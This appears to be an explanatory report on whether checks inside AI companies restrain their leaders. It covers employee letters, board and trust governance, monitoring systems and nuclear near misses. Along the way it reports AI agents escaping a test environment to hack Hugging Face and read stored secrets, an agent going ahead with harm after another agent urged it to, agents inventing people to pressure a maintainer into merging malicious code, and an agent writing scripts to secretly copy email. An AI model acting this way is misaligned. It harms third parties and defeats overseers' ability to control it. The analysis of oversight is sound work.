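On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, 1,134 people who work at frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) later put the number of signers at 1,324.

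Employees at major AI companies wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). They wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Despite the 6abc headline, they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

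The letter is good evidence that employees can speak publicly about the direction of their industry, and that staff at rival companies can organize. It is weak evidence that they can restrain a leader, because several leaders agreed with them and nobody had to disobey anyone to sign. Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI put out a supportive statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

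An earlier letter on military AI came closer to a disagreement with management. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees then urged their own companies to resist similar pressure, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). They too kept working and took no action beyond signing.

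Employees have more power when they threaten to leave. Most of OpenAI's staff did so in 2023, although they used that power to bring a leader back. The threat works only while the company can't manage without them. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for some control over the same automation that could make its signers' own refusal matter less.

### Training models to refuse

AI systems might refuse unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend training them not to help with a coup. This could work even better than relying on people to refuse, because every copy of a well-trained model would probably do so, while some soldiers in an army of thousands will obey.

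But if the training fails, it probably fails in every copy. Suppose 50 AI agents replace the 50 people in the secret plan and all respond alike. If the model has a 5 percent chance of exposing the plan, the plan stays secret 95 percent of the time, instead of 8 percent with the 50 people. A leader who finds a wording that gets an order past the model's training can use it on all 50 agents.

A chief executive may not need to trick a model into obeying if he can order a version with fewer safeguards or have engineers retrain it to stop refusing. Companies run such versions internally, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian government's Medicare portal. Whether models refuse therefore depends on rules that stop one person from changing them, and on outsiders who can test the version actually in use.

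The model also has to recognize an unlawful order. A plotter can divide his plan into tasks that each look innocent, or get a lawyer to declare an emergency decree valid. But a model that refused whenever an order's legality was in doubt might disobey an elected government that was lawfully putting down a coup, as German generals did in 1920.

### Competition between companies and states

No company or country has a monopoly on advanced AI, which makes it harder for one leader to overpower everyone else. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other in a ranking based on people's choices between two answers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Anthropic led OpenAI by 22 points and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, by 79. Under the standard formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answers to OpenAI's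 about 53 percent of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61 percent of the time.

But such rankings mostly cover models that the public can use, so they could miss a large lead inside a company. If two companies start level and one improves twice as fast, after a year the slower one will need another year at the same pace to reach the faster one's current level. METR compared Anthropic only with its own past, and Anthropic's rivals may have sped up just as much. This reply depends on the gap between companies staying small, including between their unreleased models.

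Competition offers less protection against a government than against a company. If one company refuses to help a president, he can buy from another, and he may be able to pressure all the companies in his country. American and Chinese AI companies would have little reason to defend voters in each other's countries.

### Monitoring

AI could also help people keep track of what a leader does with it. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked over 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more checks, and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people, as Raj reported. No team of employees could read a billion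 decisions, so people may learn more from such a system than from watching the agents themselves.

However, these monitors mainly look for agents that misbehave, and they might not flag an agent that faithfully carries out a chief executive's harmful order. The executive might also choose who reads the 50 cases, or use similar software to search employees' messages to find out who talked to a journalist.

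Monitoring restrains a leader only if the alerts reach someone who can act on them and whom he can't dismiss. At present that mostly depends on what the companies allow. Public evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. METR saw far more than most outsiders, but Anthropic had invited it, and it had no power to stop anything it found.

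## Whether luck can be relied on

A good outcome depends on luck when no check exists, or when the people who could step in don't know that they should. Careful leaders may happen to hold the posts that nobody oversees well, or a serious mistake may happen to do little harm.

### Luck in who leads

Suppose six people can each cause an AI disaster alone, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being dangerously unfit. The chance that all six are fit is 0.99⁶, or about 94 percent, so the chance that at least one is unfit is about 6 percent. If each person's chance is instead 3.9 percent, the share of managers in Babiak's study who reached the research threshold for psychopathy, the chance that at least one is unfit rises to about 21 percent. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for AI leaders, whom nobody has tested.

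The risk also grows over time, because each successor brings a new chance of an unfit leader. The table assumes that all six posts change hands together. Its last two columns show the chance that at least two of the six leaders are unfit at the same time, which matters if one unfit leader can't cause a disaster unless another agrees.

| Sets of six leaders so far | At least one unfit (1% each) | At least one unfit (3.9% each) | Two or more unfit at once (1% each) | Two or more unfit at once (3.9% each) |
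|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 21% | 0.15% | 2% |
| 2 | 11% | 38% | 0.3% | 4% |
| 5 | 26% | 70% | 0.7% | 10% |
| 10 | 45% | 91% | 1.5% | 19% |

If leaders stay for eight years, the tenth set takes over after 72 years. By then, even at the lower rate, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one leader has been unfit, but only a 1.5 percent chance that two have been unfit at once.

For most AI accidents, one bad leader is enough, because each company can train a model without its rivals' agreement. A company's own rules can change this. If both the chief executive and an independent committee must approve a launch, both have to fail before the company releases a dangerous model.

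The table's figures also depend on the leaders' defects being unrelated. Suppose instead that the same investors chose all six leaders, and that if they misjudged one, they misjudged them all. There would then be a 1 percent chance that all six were unfit and a 99 percent chance that none was. The risk of at least one unfit leader would fall from 6 percent to 1 percent, but the risk that all six were unfit would rise from one in a trillion to one in 100. So requiring several leaders to agree protects the public much less if the same people chose them all.

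An unfit leader may never cause a disaster and a fit one might, because what happens also depends on luck. The best-known examples come from the history of nuclear weapons.

### Petrov and Arkhipov

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning center near Moscow, told his superiors the alarm was false. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system, but he later said he had been only about 50 percent sure. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames. Petrov said that his colleagues were professional soldiers, while he had a civilian education, and that someone else on that shift might have reported a real attack.

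Petrov had no power to launch anything, so people dispute how much depended on him. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have fired on a warning from a single system. A government has an interest in saying so, but Soviet radar would have shown no missiles. Still, Soviet leaders feared an American first strike that autumn and would have had only minutes to decide. Petrov probably made a nuclear war less likely that night, but we can't know whether he prevented one.

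People disagree about what happened in Vasily Arkhipov's case. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who was on board, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after talking to Arkhipov, a senior officer of the submarine group, and to the political officer. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, doubted this story.

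In *Nuclear Folly* (2021), the historian Serhii Plokhy places the most dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced, when an American plane dropped flares. Savitsky took them for an attack and ordered a dive. But a man got stuck in the narrow hatch, and Arkhipov, who was still outside, had time to see an American ship signal an apology. If this account is right, that chance delay may have mattered as much as Arkhipov's good sense.

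It isn't clear that three officers had to agree before B-59 could fire, as popular accounts often say. In those accounts, the other submarines needed only two, and B-59 needed a third because Arkhipov happened to be traveling on it. The formal orders left the decision to Moscow, though the crew could apparently have fired without permission. If three officers each had an independent 20 percent chance of wanting to fire, all three would agree to fire 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for two. But these officers were all exhausted and had heard the same explosions, so a third opinion probably added less safety than it would have if their judgments had been independent.

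### Mistaking luck for control

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that scholars and officials overestimate how well governments control nuclear weapons. He treats an escape as lucky if the controls had nothing to do with it, or if it happened only because they failed. President John F. Kennedy's caution during the Cuban crisis couldn't have been a response to the danger on B-59, because he didn't know that the torpedo was there. Officials who credit good management for a lucky escape because the crisis ended peacefully may take the same risk again.

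A long record without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon 77 years ago, in 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year since then, the chance of avoiding one for all 77 years would have been 46 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would have been 93 percent. Someone who started out thinking these two levels of risk equally likely should now give the lower one a 67 percent chance, which still leaves a one in three chance that the risk is ten times higher. The record is much better evidence against a very high risk. At 5 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war this long would have been only 2 percent.

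The record for AI is far shorter. Four years without a catastrophe would be 89 percent likely if the risk were 3 percent a year, and almost certain if it were 0.1 percent. Someone who initially thought these two risk levels equally likely should now put the chance of the lower one at 53 percent, up from 50.

Nobody would be alive to record a disaster that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call this the "anthropic shadow" and argue that it makes people underestimate such risks. Other philosophers, including Teruji Thomas, reject the argument, and the arithmetic above doesn't depend on it.

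### The break-in at Hugging Face

For an AI incident, as for a nuclear one, we can ask whether the harm stayed small because of a designed check, an alert person or chance. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. But the harm to customers was small. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which seemed to be connected to tests of this kind.

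A designed check helped end the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's automatic monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, detected it. Dubach recounts that the agents reached the production systems on Saturday, July 11, and that the company cut off their access on Monday. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. That change suggests that the weekend slowed the response, and that the agents would have had less time if they had arrived on a Tuesday.

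OpenAI's own checks did not stop the break-in. In late May, a team there had noticed agents communicating and using the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, Axios reported. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it wasn't running its software for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

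OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials the agents had taken, but Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realized only then that its own agents were responsible, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

Chance also limited the harm. The agents happened to be looking for information that would help them pass their test, and had little use for other customers' data. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models that other developers download, but its monitoring wasn't what protected those models. Agents with the same access and a different aim might have done much more damage before Monday.

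OpenAI's training may deserve some credit, since some agents refused to take part. But OpenAI describes another agent that recognized it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, paused, and then went ahead after another agent told it to. Nobody could have relied on such refusals to protect Hugging Face.

It is hard to say how close this came to something worse. After July 13 the agents moved on to OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked its outside investigators to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. METR, one of the two organizations that investigated, says a thorough inquiry would require running the models again in similar situations, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent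 root cause investigations*).

### The maintainer who refused

Later that month, one person's judgment prevented what might have been serious harm. On July 28, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, so these figures don't show how often public products would do the same.

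In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused.

This check existed by design, since projects let maintainers reject changes partly to keep out bad code. It also depended on one person being alert, and a tired or trusting maintainer could have approved the change. AISI said that in several cases the margin was "narrow, resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

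Alertness is less reliable against repeated attempts. If an agent tries the same thing on 20 projects, and each maintainer has a 95 percent chance of catching it, the chance that all 20 catch it is only 36 percent.

Chance probably also played a part in AISI's discovery of the problem. The activity began on July 25, and AISI noticed it three days later, when its general security monitoring flagged data passing through an anonymity network. An agent using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. But staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

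### Whether near misses teach anything

Optimists can point out that organizations learn from near misses. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule had applied to the June 27 alert, OpenAI might have stopped the tests two weeks before the break-in. AISI is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. In October, three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling such incidents, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*.

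Nuclear history supports this argument up to a point. In November 1979, a training exercise got into the live computers of NORAD, the American and Canadian air defense command, and its screens showed a massive Soviet attack. NORAD then built a separate site for testing. That dealt with the cause of the 1979 alarm, but in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false alarm.

AI companies have had more incidents since July. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on November 18 that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI was unsure why the agent had behaved this way. Unless the company knows what kept the agent from running the scripts, it can't count on the next agent to stop at the same point. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*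 (Verma, 2026) argues that companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what the models can do.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from near misses. Before the Challenger disaster, several shuttles had returned safely with damaged seals, and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) found in experiments that people rated a fictional spacecraft manager about as highly when only luck had saved his mission as when nothing had gone wrong. A board might judge Ben, the chief executive who misread a test result, the same way after his lucky launch.

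Another objection is that nobody can refute the claim that every escape was lucky. A disaster would confirm that the danger was real, and if none happens, people can say that luck prevented it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who would accept no record as evidence of control. It also applies to the opposite claim, since someone determined to believe in the system can describe every near miss as proof that it worked.

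A better approach is to say in advance which check should stop a problem and then record which check stops it. Suppose a company has three independent checks, and each stops 90 percent of the incidents that reach it. Of 1,000 incidents, the first check would stop 900, the second 90 and the third nine, and one would get through. If 200 incidents reached the third check instead of the expected ten, the first two would be working badly, even if the third happened to stop all 200.

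Such a count needs records of the incidents that stopped early as well as the alarming ones. Eurasia Review argues for reports in a common format that give the agent's task, the limit it broke, how people contained it and what harm it did. Companies can also test a safeguard without waiting for an accident, for example by submitting a harmless imitation of malicious code to see whether reviewers catch it.

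## Whether checks inside AI companies have held

The clearest sign that a check works is that it stops a leader who wanted to go ahead. The people applying it need information, authority and independence, and few inside AI companies have had all three. OpenAI's directors came closest in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman, but he was back within five days.

### The board that dismissed Altman

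OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

The directors had authority and considerable independence, but they lacked information. Toner said that Altman had withheld information from them for years and sometimes lied, and that the directors learned about the 2022 launch of ChatGPT from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, testified in 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman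 sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but she agrees with Toner on this point.

Other complaints concerned safety reviews. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to the GPT-4 model, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He also didn't tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

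The board's independence depended on who happened to be on it. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He waited until most directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several directors left in quick succession. By November 2023 the board had six members, including Altman and Brockman, so a majority for dismissal required the votes of all four others.

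### Five days in November

The four directors dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that day. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors gave the staff little explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been candid with the board.

Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly either way. But investors were about to buy some of the employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal would probably fall through if the company collapsed. Investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied the computers it relied on, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and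 resigned.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The threat to leave could only work on directors who cared more about saving the company than keeping Altman out. Sutskever was one of them, and he changed sides. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley lost their seats, while Adam D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

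### Whether the directors were right

On one view, the directors judged Altman correctly but had too little leverage. A board that meets occasionally gets most of its information from the chief executive, so it can't do its job if it doesn't believe him. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but OpenAI could not operate without its staff and Microsoft's computers, and the staff and Microsoft sided with him. Toner and McCauley later concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", as Hetzner reported.

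On the other view, the directors handled the dismissal so badly that they deserved to lose. Murati had complained about Altman's conduct, but she testified that she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Khaleej Times reported that she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". If the directors couldn't persuade one of Altman's critics, they had little chance of persuading 700 other employees. Sutskever recalled no discussion among the directors about interviewing the people named in his memo, even though much of the memo was secondhand.

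An outside review gave some support to both views. Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted in good faith and within their powers, but without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This didn't establish that the directors were wrong about him, because conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one.

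Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, which is a reason to question their independence. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt it, but that he was too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't judge the investigation either.

The directors may have been right about Altman and still have handled his dismissal badly. Asking Microsoft and senior staff for their views would have shown the directors how strong the opposition was, but it might also have warned Altman. They could still have questioned a few firsthand witnesses in confidence and written down their reasons before acting. That might have won over Murati, though probably not employees who were about to sell their shares.

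### Murati and the safety board

Another check at OpenAI had worked that year because one executive asked a colleague about something Altman had told her. The company's deployment safety board reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model didn't need this review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She asked Jason Kwon, who ran the department at the time, and found that his account differed from Altman's. She said she then sent the model to the board.

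Murati's testimony is better evidence about this review than Sutskever's memo, which relied on her account. She said under oath that Altman's statement was untrue. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that she also called the difference a "misalignment" between Altman and Kwon, which could mean there was a misunderstanding. Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest.

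Murati had the authority to send the model for review, but she had the necessary information only because she doubted her boss and checked. She also wasn't independent of him, since he could have dismissed her. A more trusting executive might have released the model without a review. A better procedure would require the legal department to send any exemption to the safety board in writing, so the board would find out even if nobody was suspicious.

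### The conditions of OpenAI's restructuring

After Altman's return, OpenAI gave him a role in overseeing himself. In May 2024 it announced a new Safety and Security Committee with Altman among its leaders (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). That September the company turned it into a committee that oversees management. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

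OpenAI then proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could challenge the plan because they oversee charities. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests.

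The attorneys general attached conditions, which appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main ones are:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
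- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair can't sit on the company's board, but he can attend that board's meetings and receives the same information as its members.
- Within a year, at least one other director must sit only on the nonprofit's board.
- The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to give up control of the company or change its mission.

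Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The nonprofit tried to do so in 2023 but failed, which arguably supports his point.

There is now some evidence against his view. Kolter testified in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public.

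Delaying a model is probably easier than dismissing a chief executive because it gives staff much less reason to resign. But the lack of pushback may mean either that management accepted delays it disliked or that the committee asked only for delays management didn't mind. It would help to know which models the committee delayed, for how long, and what Altman had wanted.

### What the safety committee can see

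The committee's authority is fairly clear over releases but less clear over training and internal tests. California's conditions require a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained how it interprets that phrase. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, so a committee that reviewed only releases would not have stopped them.

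The committee also needs to learn about problems in time. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, too many for part-time directors to read themselves. The committee therefore depends on management or outside investigators to tell it what happened. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its inquiry into the attack, but the public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs in May and June.

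Limited independence is another weakness. In early September 2026, Altman and every other member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July, OpenAI had added two directors, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both men's companies are significant OpenAI customers, so both have a business relationship with the company they oversee, though that doesn't make either a bad director.

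Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop a common method for training models on human feedback, joined the nonprofit's board and the safety committee on September 9. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano 2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director who says this in public seems less likely than most to approve whatever management proposes, and Christiano can understand a technical report without help.

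Delaware's condition requires two directors, including Kolter, who sit only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's appointment seems to meet this condition if he sits only on that board. California's version requires a "current" director, which might mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI before 2023, designed a different check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company chose the first trustees. When it announced the trust in 2023, it said they would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust should have five members, with expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

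The trust holds one special share, called Class T, that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to replace directors until a majority of the board was willing to dismiss him.

The trustees normally hear about release decisions afterwards, so they could more easily use that power to punish a reckless launch than to prevent one. They might still deter Amodei if he expected them to find out and act.

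Shareholders can also change the trust's powers. Under the original design, a large enough majority could do so without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic called a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could help defeat the trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to defeat their board.

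Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold another special share, Class F, with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so Amodei needs three of the other six to agree with him. One of the six is his sister Daniela, the company's president and board chair.

Having to persuade three colleagues restrains Dario Amodei somewhat. But the seven founders have worked together for years and left OpenAI as a group, so they may well make the same mistakes. Daniela Amodei also sits on the board committee for nominations and governance. Stock exchange rules would normally exclude her because she is a senior manager and the committee's members must be independent. Anthropic is exempt from that rule because the trust, which is meant to restrain management, controls the board, according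 to KSL.

The trust may become more powerful as the founders leave, because their special share eventually disappears. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic then, though he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

### Founders with a majority of the votes

At Meta, Zuckerberg doesn't need the agreement of any other shareholder. He holds almost all of a class of shares with ten votes each, while ordinary shares have one. A founder who owned every ten-vote share would have a majority with just over 9 percent of the company, because ten such shares out of a total of 110 would carry half the votes.

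Meta's directors can legally dismiss Mark Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he can replace them. They may be well informed and still have little independence, because they need his votes to keep their seats. Other shareholders can complain but can't outvote him. For years Meta resisted activist investors who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times. A board that had to answer to those investors might have acted sooner, although many ordinary shareholders also care more about profit than safety.

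Musk's position at xAI is similar. xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation but dropped that status the next year. The Straits Times contrasts Musk's power at SpaceX, xAI's owner, with Anthropic's plan to divide control among seven people. The Anthropic founders' votes don't depend on how much of the company they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, while Zuckerberg would lose his majority if he sold enough shares.

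### What a stock market listing changes

Going public could make company leaders more accountable, because a public company must publish its risks and finances, and investors can sue if it misleads them. But these founders have arranged their shares so that outside investors can't outvote them. Anthropic's shares were trading by November 20, 2026, and its ordinary shares together have 49.9 percent of the votes on general matters.

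Investors can still put pressure on a leader through the share price. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports a closing price of $88.91 that day, which made Amodei's roughly 245 million shares and options worth about $21.8 billion. If delaying a model cut the price by 10 percent, his stake would lose about $2.2 billion. Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80 percent of their shares to charity, so his personal loss would be closer to $440 million. His employees' shares would fall too, and their reaction matters because they can resign and, on Mowshowitz's reading, help overrule the trust.

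Several of Anthropic's suppliers have also become shareholders. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers financing, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock, and Google invested about $10 billion. Anthropic created a class of shares for business partners that generally has no votes. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, but a supplier can pressure a company that depends on its computers even without a vote.

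OpenAI may list its shares in 2027. California's conditions would let the nonprofit keep its power over the company's directors, because nobody can create new shares with a vote on directors without the nonprofit's written approval. But the nonprofit's board can decide to give up its control. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's powers and the safety committee's contract will survive a listing. Public investors expecting fast growth would give the directors another reason to dislike delays, even though the directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' finances in safety decisions.

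### Pauses and pledges

AI companies showed some restraint in 2026. Whether a check caused it depends on whether that check would have stopped a leader who wanted to carry on.

| Act of restraint | Who decided | What limited the leader's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal delays of OpenAI models, before May 2026 | The Safety and Security Committee | The committee's power to halt a release |
| OpenAI's pause of some work on its Astra model, August | The company | A framework the company wrote and can rewrite |
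| OpenAI's 11-day training halt, September | The company | No outside order |
| OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The company | The committee could have required it, but accounts credit the company |
| Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, September | The company | Its reputation |

OpenAI's written rules had some influence on it but didn't bind it. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company is supposed to stop developing a model that reaches a "critical" level of capability until it has set out suitable safeguards. As Astra approached that level in hacking, OpenAI paused some of its work and promised new safeguards. It restarted its largest training run on August 28 and soon afterwards classed Astra as critical, but it hadn't yet updated the framework, according to Not For Private Gain. The campaign complains that OpenAI was inventing its safeguards as it needed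 them. Pausing and then improvising safeguards is still better than not pausing, but OpenAI alone decided when the safeguards were good enough.

In May 2026 OpenAI had also published its narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. California can penalize the company for violating it, but Not For Private Gain points out that it omits some of the older framework's promises, including the one to stop developing a critical model.

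Anthropic dropped its promise to stop if its models outpaced its safety research, so that promise didn't bind it either. The first version of its safety policy, from 2023, required the board to approve any change after consulting the trust. If Anthropic followed that procedure, Amodei didn't make the decision alone, but the directors approved a change they could have blocked. They may have had a good reason, since rivals might have kept going even if Anthropic stopped. Anthropic did pause some of its training in the summer of 2026, and no outsider ordered it to.

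According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic makes clear in its stock market filing that it will admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but won't slow down alone. In the filing, Anthropic also describes recursive self-improvement as necessary to keep up with rivals. This is consistent with Amodei's request for a law that limits everyone, but Anthropic has now told investors in writing that it won't limit itself.

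Anthropic has partly kept its promise to admit evaluators. It gave METR access to its data and staff, though it removed evidence from the published report. OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators, but it had earlier limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack to one week of events.

Such evaluators can supply the information that a part-time board lacks, but they can't stop a release, and the company can stop inviting them. They would be a stronger check if they reported directly to OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust and if management needed that body's consent to end their access.

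### Employees who speak up

Employees often know about a problem before any director or evaluator does, but until 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements forbade departing staff to criticize the company. Those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, said he had signed only to keep his shares. Hetzner reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on safety, gave up his shares so that he could speak freely.

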